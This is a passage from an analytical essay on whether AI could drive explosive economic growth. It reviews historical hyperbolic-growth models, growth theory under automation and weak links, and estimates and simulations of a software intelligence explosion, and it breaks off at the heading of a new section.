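The continuous reading has a clearer mechanism behind it. Kremer starts from the fact that once somebody has invented something, any number of people can use it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until it has used up any gain in food production. Better technology then leads to more people rather than richer people, and those people produce more ideas. The result is that population *P* grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

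(1/*P*) × d*P*/d*t* = *cP*

This is hyperbolic growth, with the same exponent of 2 as in Solomonoff's example of self-improving computers. In Kremer's data, population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. Across the whole record, the annual growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for every additional billion people.

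Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another before 1500. Those with more land, and so presumably more people at the start, had faster technological change. This supports the mechanism without relying on the world totals, but there were few such regions and they differed in many other ways.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to two thousand years of population data. They calculated, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

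Roodman applied the same idea to output and allowed for chance. In his model, the growth rate of output *Y* is the sum of a term proportional to *Y*<sup>*B*</sup>, a small constant term for decay, and a random term. Any *B* above zero tends to make growth hyperbolic. His preferred estimate of *B* for the period since 10,000 BC is 0.55, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by almost half. Random shocks have lasting effects because a plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy and therefore all its later growth. When Roodman simulated twenty alternative histories from the same starting point, output became infinite by 3000 BC in one and was still finite in AD 5000 in others.

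Starting from actual output in 2019, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, gives a 95 percent range of 16 years either side, which assumes that the model is right. Other reasonable choices of data moved the median to 2041 or 2060, and fitting the model to population alone moved it to 2175. When Roodman used a million years of data, the estimated chance that humanity would never take off was 98 percent.

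Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could collapse as well as explode. In one of his simulations, the economy uses up natural resources as its growth accelerates, and output then falls to almost nothing.

The model also fits the past few centuries poorly. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Growth was unusually high in the rest of the nineteenth century and has been unusually low since 1990. His fitted curve reaches $500 trillion (in 1990 prices) in 2037, which implies about $130 trillion in 2026. Actual output is now close to $90 trillion if it has grown by about 3 percent a year since 2019.

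### Jumps or continuous acceleration

Garfinkel argues that a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a continuous acceleration over ten thousand years. If he is right, the record contains one well-documented acceleration, so there is no long-run trend of accelerating growth to extrapolate.

In a reply to Garfinkel, Christiano agreed that the data before 1500 are too poor to settle the question. Growth appears to have been faster from the year 1 to 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, but this depends on the estimate that 170 million people were alive in the year 1. If the true figure was 255 million, which is within the stated margin of error, growth did not speed up between the two periods. Christiano still favored continuous acceleration because growth clearly kept speeding up in the centuries after 1500, for which the data are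 better, and because a model with several separate eras has more numbers to adjust and so can fit almost anything.

Evidence on productivity supports Garfinkel's side. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. He also found that this amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between steps, the percentage growth rate of productivity therefore falls. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found the same pattern across countries and periods.

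Roodman has come to find jumps quite plausible, and in his reply to Garfinkel he gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. But he points out that jumps don't rule out an explosion. If each of Hanson's growth modes is over a hundred times faster than the last and lasts for a similar number of doublings, a mode in which the economy doubles in weeks would soon give way to one in which it doubles in hours.

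The weakest part of Hanson's forecast is that it rests on only two past transitions between economic modes, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The third factor in his calculation compares human population growth with the evolution of animal brains, which is a different kind of process. The three factors are strikingly similar, but the first two depend on prehistoric data, which *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes as "pretty poor".

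### The slowdown, and whether AI could end it

According to Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), the world economy's doubling time shrank for most of history along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century. The trend ended around 1960, most likely because richer people began to have fewer children. The average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s. In Kremer's basic model, more output always leads to more people and therefore more inventors, but this no longer holds once rising incomes lower the birth rate.

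Kremer had anticipated this slowdown. In a fuller version of his model, incomes slowly rise because population can't grow fast enough to absorb every improvement in technology, and high incomes eventually reduce population growth. The slowdown is therefore consistent with his explanation of the past, but it undermines extending the old curve. Korotayev also finds that a hyperbola fits the past well, and he interprets the date at which the curve becomes infinite as a turning point after which change slows.

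The main reply is that AI could restore the missing link between output and the number of researchers. Ideas would still raise output, and a richer economy could buy more computing power, and so have more AI researchers, whatever happened to the birth rate. In the models that Ord reviews, the amount of AI research labor equals computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

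This argument is sound within its limits, but the historical record can't show that AI will be able to do the work of human inventors. If AI can, the old growth curve would be a poor guide to what follows. A child takes two decades or more to become a researcher, while a company can start another copy of an AI as soon as it has a chip to run it on. The feedback loop could therefore run much faster than in the past, but it could also stall for lack of things that population growth never depended on, such as advanced chips.

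### What the record can and cannot forecast

The record shows that world growth has accelerated greatly at least once. In 1700 the world economy grew by a fraction of one percent a year, and a forecast that it would keep growing at that rate would have been badly wrong. The steadiness of recent decades is therefore not enough to justify a forecast that growth will remain near 3 percent for the next century. The record also gives some support to Kremer's explanation that growth speeds up when more people are working on new ideas.

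The long record of world growth can't provide a date for takeoff, because the result depends on which period's trend is extended. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extended the trends of different periods to the point where they reached infinity. Data from the years 0 to 500 gave dates between 1700 and 2000, data from 500 to 1000 gave about 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 gave the late twentieth century.

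The record also cannot show who would cause the next acceleration or gain from it, because world totals combine everyone's output. Christiano gives the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. Once it makes up a tenth of world output, it adds about five percentage points to world growth. The totals would be the same whether one company or ten thousand owned that part.

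## What growth theory says about an automated economy

Economists who apply growth theory to automation assume that AI can do the work of human inventors and other workers, then work out what would follow. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, covers models with outcomes ranging from a moderate acceleration in growth to infinite output at a finite date. Much of the argument is about "explosive growth", which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent.

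### Capital, labor and ideas

Growth models start from three inputs. Capital is everything people have built to produce other things, such as machines, buildings and computers. Labor is the work people do, and ideas are the methods for combining the two. A common formula is:

*Y* = *A* × *K*<sup>*α*</sup> × *L*<sup>1−*α*</sup>

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the stock of ideas, *K* is capital and *L* is labor. The exponent *α* is capital's share of income, which averaged 0.35 in American private business from 1950 to 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

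With that exponent, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 27 percent, because each worker now has twice as many machines to look after. But the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles, so a country can't grow forever by saving alone. Doubling both capital and labor doubles output, since a second factory with a second workforce should produce as much as the first. Both factories can use the same ideas, so if ideas also improve, output more than doubles.

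An economy can invest in more capital and more research, but it can't produce more workers the same way. In this framework, AI matters mainly because it could let money buy any quantity of labor.

### When machines do all the work

If machines can do every job, output depends on capital alone, and twice as many machines produce twice as much. Suppose an economy saves a fraction *s* of its output, loses a fraction *d* of its capital to wear each year, and produces *a* units of output per unit of capital. Its growth rate is then:

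*g* = *s* × *a* − *d*

If an economy saves 30 percent of its output and its capital depreciates by 5 percent a year, capital that yields a third of its value each year makes the economy grow by 5 percent a year and double in 14 years. If capital yields its full value each year, the economy grows by 25 percent a year and doubles in about three years. To double within a year, the economy would need capital that yields three and a half times its value annually.

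Full automation produces fast growth only if machines are also cheap relative to what they produce. Jones and Tonetti's model starts with capital worth two and a half years of output and investment of 20 percent of output. A fully automated economy with those numbers would grow by 3 percent a year, about the world's current rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000 to build. They take one estimate of the computation a human brain performs, a thousand trillion operations a second, and price it at 2023 hardware costs. In their model, where AI workers and other capital both grow through investment, annual growth could then exceed 30 percent if the economy saved at least a fifth of its output. If each worker cost $50,000, the economy would have to save about 46 percent. The calculation treats depreciation as negligible, which is harder to defend for computer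 chips than for buildings, and assumes that AI software will be as efficient as the brain.

Hanson's earlier *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. He assumes that labor receives a quarter of income, population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Under these assumptions, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year while people do the work, doubling every 16 years. Once machines can fill the same jobs, growth rises to 45 percent a year and the doubling time falls to 18 months. Growth jumps because labor, which had been one of the slowest-growing inputs, now expands as fast as falling computer prices allow.

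Hanson chose numbers he considered cautious, but he also assumed that new machines are available instantly and never wear out. Growth in this version settles at a new constant rate. When he let technology improve with production experience, steady growth disappeared once the human share of income fell from 25 percent to 24. Because such a small change has such a large effect, the direction of the model's results is more trustworthy than its specific numbers.

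### Adding the production of ideas

Growth keeps accelerating if ideas continue to improve after machines take over production, because better ideas make every machine more productive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two forms of acceleration. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that output would become infinite in a finite time.

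Type I follows if machines do all the production while ideas improve at an unchanged pace. If ideas improve by 2 percent a year in the example with saving of 30 percent and capital that yields a third of its value each year, growth starts at 7 percent and reaches 17 percent after 35 years and 37 percent after 70. Growth takes decades to accelerate this much because research has not sped up.

Type II becomes possible when machines do the research too, because higher output then pays for more research. Whether it happens depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the American economy according to which doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2<sup>0.32</sup>, or about 25 percent. Doubling capital raises output by a factor of 2<sup>*β*</sup>, where *β* measures how much of production the economy can expand through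 investment. If both doublings together more than double output, each round of reinvestment is proportionally larger than the last, and growth is hyperbolic. This happens when:

*β* + 0.32 > 1

| Situation | *β* | Effect of doubling capital | Effect of doubling research | Combined effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the remaining work, as now | 0.35 | 1.27 times | 1.25 times | 1.59 times |
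| Threshold | 0.68 | 1.60 times | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| Machines do everything | 1 | 2 times | 1.25 times | 2.5 times |

Ideas can therefore become much harder to find without preventing an explosion, as long as the economy can also expand nearly everything else. Aghion and colleagues give a reason to be less sure that the figure of 0.32 would apply to AI. Human researchers need ever longer training to reach the frontier of their field, and an AI that can absorb far more knowledge may escape this problem. But an AI could still run short of easy discoveries, a situation Aghion and colleagues compare to having better fishermen but no more fish in the pond.

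The amount of research could also rise abruptly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that worldwide research effort is growing by less than 5 percent a year, and that the cognitive labor of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. It concludes that AI able to replace researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up most, and that fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, will speed up less. Other models, such as those in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), address the narrower question of how much AI research could accelerate itself.

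Davidson also argued in Open Philanthropy's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that AI could bring back accelerating growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30 percent chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. These figures are judgments about whether the growth models apply. Most of the models predict explosive growth once AI can replace people at all or nearly all tasks.

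### Weak links

The disagreement is sharper about an economy in which machines do most tasks but not all. The outcome there depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is one or more, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of any other. In one example from Aghion and colleagues with an elasticity of one, automating half of production and half of research can be enough for infinite output. If the elasticity is below one, the scarcest input limits total output, however abundant the others become.

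Economists call such scarce inputs weak links. The idea comes from Michael Kremer, who also modeled population and technology. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that his theory was partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which a failed rubber seal destroyed in 1986. The economist William Baumol described a related effect, now called Baumol's cost disease. When farms and factories become more productive, their products get cheaper, and a larger share of spending goes to work that is hard to speed up, such as nursing or teaching. The economy's growth rate then comes to depend mostly on these slow sectors.

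Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and production consists of ten equally costly tasks. Then 1/*Y* is the average of 1/*Y*<sub>*i*</sub> over all the tasks, where *Y* is output and *Y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the amount of each task done. At the start, every *Y*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1, so *Y* is 1. If AI can do unlimited amounts of five of the tasks, their terms fall to zero, the average falls to one half, and output only doubles. If AI can do unlimited amounts of nine, the average falls to one tenth and output rises tenfold. Similarly, when a project's steps must be done in sequence, eliminating half of the hours only lets a team finish twice as many projects.

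Jones and Tonetti give the general formula. If tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs become free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−*s*))<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup>, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Tasks that become free, by share of costs | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (all software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
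| One third (about half of all labor) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90 percent | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99 percent | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. At that value, if cognitive labor accounts for a third of the economy, an unlimited free supply of it would raise output by less than a fifth. They base the choice on studies of how easily capital replaces labor, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates should be upper bounds, because they include firms' ability to automate further tasks. Jones and Tonetti also cite computers' share of American business income, which fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing power could easily replace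 other inputs, that share should have risen.

The table assumes that workers whose tasks are automated don't move to the remaining tasks. If they moved and did the new work equally well, at an elasticity of 0.5 automating half of all tasks would raise output fourfold, and automating 90 percent would raise it a hundredfold. This follows from Jones and Tonetti's formula for concentrating a fixed workforce on fewer tasks. In practice, many displaced programmers could not quickly become electricians, so the gain would start near the table's figures and grow as people retrained.

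Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, connects weak links to the long stability of American growth. Income per person has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. People today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. In a May 2026 talk, Jones gave the example of radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because they do much else besides reading scans. Jones expects AI to change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but gradually. He adds that weak links don't delay the harm from AI in the same way, since breaking a single link can do great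 damage.

### How fast the remaining tasks disappear

Weak links limit how much an economy can produce at a given level of automation, but they don't directly limit its growth rate, which depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and other inputs fixed, output would double every year if the share of tasks that still needed people halved every year, from 50 percent to 25 and then to 12.5.

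Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth can stay steady while automation approaches 100 percent. In their simulation, labor still earns about two thirds of income because the few tasks left to people become more valuable. This may explain why two centuries of automation have not visibly accelerated growth.

In Jones and Tonetti's equations, when capital and labor receive constant shares of income and the elasticity is 0.3, income per person grows at roughly the rate at which people themselves improve, plus 1.43 times the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. They put that fraction at 1.7 percent for the American economy as a whole. In their faster scenario, which extends the record of the computer industry to the whole economy, the fraction starts at 4 percent. For growth to reach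 30 percent a year, machines would have to take over nearly a fifth of the remaining tasks each year.

In their simulations, if AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at constant growth. If every industry behaves like the computer industry, growth reaches almost 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the version Jones presented in May, growth in this faster scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040. Even the explosive path would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because growth would rise gradually.

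Critics of Jones mostly dispute how soon automation will come rather than his logic. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey traces the wider disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

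The historical estimates can't settle this. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates, a method they call heroic. When they halve the resulting automation rate, the minimum gap between the annual improvement rates of machines and workers falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Even perfect historical data would describe machines that took over one kind of task at a time, and an AI that could learn most jobs from instructions and examples would not have to follow that pattern.

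### When the last tasks fall

The last few percent of tasks have a disproportionately large effect. Jones and Tonetti compare three long-run cases. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, automating the rest raises output about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, or 20-fold at 0.5. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. If machines eventually do every task and keep improving, the economy becomes the machine-only one described above, and growth explodes. If the human share shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, either outcome is possible.

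In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past automation, growth follows nearly identical paths for 75 years whether people keep doing 3 percent of tasks forever or all tasks are eventually automated, though the two cases lead to very different futures. Growth statistics could therefore be little help in telling early which case applied. It would be more useful to have evidence on whether machines can do particular hard tasks, such as caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building.

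Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves its own intelligence without limit. If physical tasks remain essential and the AI can't make them more productive, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output explodes only if the AI also finds better ways to build, move and repair things.

The same logic applies within AI research, where a few tasks that only people can do may hold back the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows this with a model of the same type.

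### Why ten-year estimates are so small

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. According to Jones and Tonetti, his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* concludes that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade, or less than 1 percent in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7 percent over the decade.

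This kind of estimate multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will profitably take over by the average saving on each. For example, if AI affected tasks worth 5 percent of output and cut their cost by 15 percent, the economy would gain 0.75 percent. Two estimates can easily differ sevenfold, because one may multiply a somewhat larger share of tasks by a somewhat larger saving.

Forecasts of explosive growth use the same arithmetic as Acemoglu's estimate but different assumptions. They assume that AI can do nearly all tasks instead of a small share, that the number of AI workers grows with investment, and that AI speeds up research, which leads to further gains. They also allow decades for these changes. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore consistent with explosive growth in the 2040s, but it would be of little use for predicting the next ten years if AI learned to do most office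 work in three. It is a reasonable guide to the effect of AI that remains a tool for a limited set of jobs. Of its assumptions, the share of tasks AI can do is the most vulnerable to rapid progress.

### Land, energy, human preference and regulation

Some inputs would stay scarce even if machines could do every job. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who raise such objections rarely estimate how much growth would be possible before the limit took hold. Under their condition, growth remains hyperbolic as long as *β* exceeds 0.68, so fixed inputs such as land could account for up to 32 percent of income without preventing hyperbolic growth.

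That answer holds only if land's share of income stays constant. If other inputs can't easily replace land, land becomes more expensive as everything else grows, so its share rises and *β* eventually falls below the threshold. Even so, an economy that could never exceed ten times its present output could grow by 30 percent a year for almost nine years.

Energy is similar. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly, and physics limits how much of a plant's heat can become electricity. That physical limit applies to the efficiency of each plant, not the number of plants, so takeoff speed depends more on how fast an automated economy could build them.

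People may also want humans to do some kinds of work. Hanson tested this by reserving a fifth of labor's original share for jobs that only humans could fill. The doubling time rose from 18 months to 27, which still means growth of about 36 percent a year. But his model keeps the human share of spending fixed. If people spent a growing part of their income on human teachers, musicians and carers as other things became cheap, these services would become a weak link and growth would slow much more. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection underrates an AI that can flexibly replace human workers. Their reply is convincing for work that customers judge by the result, but less so when they care who does it, as a congregation might if it wants a human priest.

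Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously than most other objections. Governments could restrict the training or use of AI, but to prevent explosive growth altogether they would generally have to cooperate worldwide for a long time, despite strong incentives to defect and the falling cost of training AI. National licensing rules for medicine, construction and transport could delay the economic effects without a global agreement.

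## Models of AI improving AI

Licensing rules for hospitals and building sites would do little to slow research that AI companies do on their own computers, so that research could speed up well before the rest of the economy. Forecasters use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a scenario in which AI keeps accelerating its own development while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Several models address whether this could happen. The answer depends on two opposing effects. Better software supplies more research labor, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

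### From human researchers to software

Most of these models start from an equation that Charles Jones, the economist who also studies weak links, published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

Here *A* is software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI does with a given amount of computing power. *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is a constant. Suddenly doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^*λ*. The exponent *λ* is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

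Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *δ* × *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>. This rate falls as *A* rises, so a team of fixed size improves efficiency by a smaller percentage each year. Under this model, software has kept improving at a steady rate because the number of researchers has kept growing.

That changes if AI can do all the research. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so, as Ord explains, research labor equals computing power *C* times software efficiency *A*. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives:

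growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *C*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>

With *C* fixed, growth speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. Forecasters usually combine the two into a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, called the returns to software research, so growth speeds up when *r* is above 1. *r* is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so forecasters can estimate it from years in which people did the research.

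Here *r* always means *λ*/*β*, but Ord uses the letter for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β* in his version of the equation. Both equal 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but their other values differ. For example, if *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, *λ*/*β* is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an example. A computer runs one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the computer can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months and progress is slowing. If it takes three papers, they need six weeks and progress is speeding up. The threshold is four papers, twice as many as the first doubling took, which corresponds to an *r* of 1.

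How sharply progress accelerates depends on *λ* as well as *r*. Each doubling takes 2<sup>*λ*(1/*r*−1)</sup> times as long as the one before. If *λ* is 0.3, each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the last when *r* is 1.5, and 107 percent as long when *r* is 0.75. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a month.

| | Each doubling takes 93 percent as long | Each takes the same time | Each takes 107 percent as long |
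|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings completed after 6 months | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Doublings completed after 12 months | 25 | 12 | 9 |
| Gain in efficiency after 12 months | 34 million times | 4,096 times | 512 times |
| Time for unlimited doublings | 14.3 months | Infinite | Infinite |

In the first case, all the doublings after the first take a little over 13 months in total, because 0.93 + 0.93<sup>2</sup> + 0.93<sup>3</sup> + … = 13.3. Even the slowing path is very fast at first. Forethought estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, a fourfold gain in a year. With an *r* below 1, progress therefore can't keep accelerating, but it could still be rapid for a year or two.

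### Estimates of *r*

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, for example, Forethought divides a typical improvement of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an *r* of 4. Most of the other figures below come from the research group Epoch AI, but the one for language models comes from a list of published estimates that Tadepalli compiled.

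| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning and scheduling | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | – |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | – |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | – |

Forethought bases its estimate mainly on image recognition, where the data are best, and raises it for two reasons. Developers also improve models after the main training stage, for example by giving them tools, and these gains multiply the gains from training. Some improvements let AI do new things rather than do the same things with less computing power. Forethought's best guess after these adjustments is 1 to 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power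 for experiments and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth.

The data behind all these figures are poor. Nobody has a record of total research effort, so researchers count papers, employees or graduates in a field. This misses ideas from elsewhere, such as image-recognition techniques later used in language models. If outside research grew more slowly than the field, the true *r* is higher than the estimate. Efficiency measures also tend to be averages over several years, which hide changes in pace. A larger problem is that the equation describes research inputs that grew gradually, while the forecasts apply it to a workforce that might grow a thousandfold in a year. Most of the central estimates are above 1, which makes an explosion plausible, but the adjustments are as large as the gap between those estimates and 1.

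### How large an explosion might be

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, turns the equation into a simulation. The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, and it keeps the company's computing power constant from then on. It is run many times with different values for four uncertain inputs.

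| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speedup in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| *λ*, with computing power for experiments held fixed | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The company has 900 times as much research labor as before, but the median speedup is only eightfold because the AIs would duplicate work and compete for the same chips. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the room for improvement is mostly guesswork. They assume that the first such AI will need about ten thousand times as much computation to train as a human brain uses while growing up, then guess how far human learning falls short of the best possible. In the simulation, *r* declines as software improves and reaches zero when no further improvement is possible, so every explosion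 eventually ends.

The simulation gives roughly a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and roughly a 20 percent chance of more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the pace of 2020 to 2024, when better software and more hardware together raised effective compute about tenfold a year. Three years is about the time from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to the first ChatGPT. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI or far more room for improvement than the simulation allows.

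These one-year results would be almost the same without any acceleration after the initial jump. In the simulation, software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. A constant sixfold speedup would produce that in a year, and 60 percent of the values assumed for the initial speedup are higher than six. Ten years of progress in one year would take a constant twentyfold speedup, which 17 percent of the values exceed. Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. The chance of three years' progress within four months is 41 percent in the simulation, but would be about 21 percent with constant speedups. The 60 percent figure depends mainly on the initial speedup, which is based on a survey of five researchers, a simple economic model and similar estimates.

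The median *r* of 1.2 is also fragile. Davidson and Houlden start with 1.4 for image recognition and raise it to 4 in two steps, to account for smarter models and improvements after training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scale of hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because earlier research would have used up some of the easy gains.

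The reduction from 4 to 3 looks too small for a model in which labor and computing power contribute equally to research. If both grew equally fast in the past, labor accounts for only half of the measured return, and the figure should fall to 2. The remaining steps would bring it to about 0.8, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden reply that the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models, and that developers can't run more of these than before because the models have grown along with computing power. That could justify the smaller reduction, but it also implies that research depends on very large experiments, which is a serious obstacle to an explosion on a fixed number of chips.

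### Experiments need chips

Even a million AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power. If it is above 1, careful thought can replace most experiments, and the condition for an explosion is still that *r* exceeds 1. If it is below 1, the need for experiments limits research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers alone would have been enough to cause one.

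The simulation assumes the intermediate case, an elasticity of exactly 1, which requires multiplying an *r* based on total research effort by labor's share of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. With that share, the estimate of 1.9 for language models falls to about 0.6.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers in that time. If the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other. In the simplest version of the analysis, each 1 percent change in relative prices went with a 2.58 percent change in computing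 power per employee. That ratio is the elasticity, and it is high enough for an explosion to be possible.

Whitfill and Wu's other version assumes that what matters is how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its leading models. Such experiments became more expensive as the models grew. This version gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two versions use the same 27 observations but support opposite conclusions.

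The negative result is especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power each company used for research. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, although that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. The ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model.

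The underlying disagreement is whether small experiments can replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative tests and stop a run once the result is clear. Better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given quality.

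If results from experiments a thousandth the size carry over, a company can run a thousand times as many, but this is a one-time gain unless AI keeps getting better at extrapolating. Some methods may also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that algorithms for the main training stage improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. If improvements work mainly on larger models, a company with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of ways to use those improvements. Randomly giving research teams different computing budgets would provide better evidence than more analysis of past spending, but it would be expensive at the scale that matters.

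### The time around the loop

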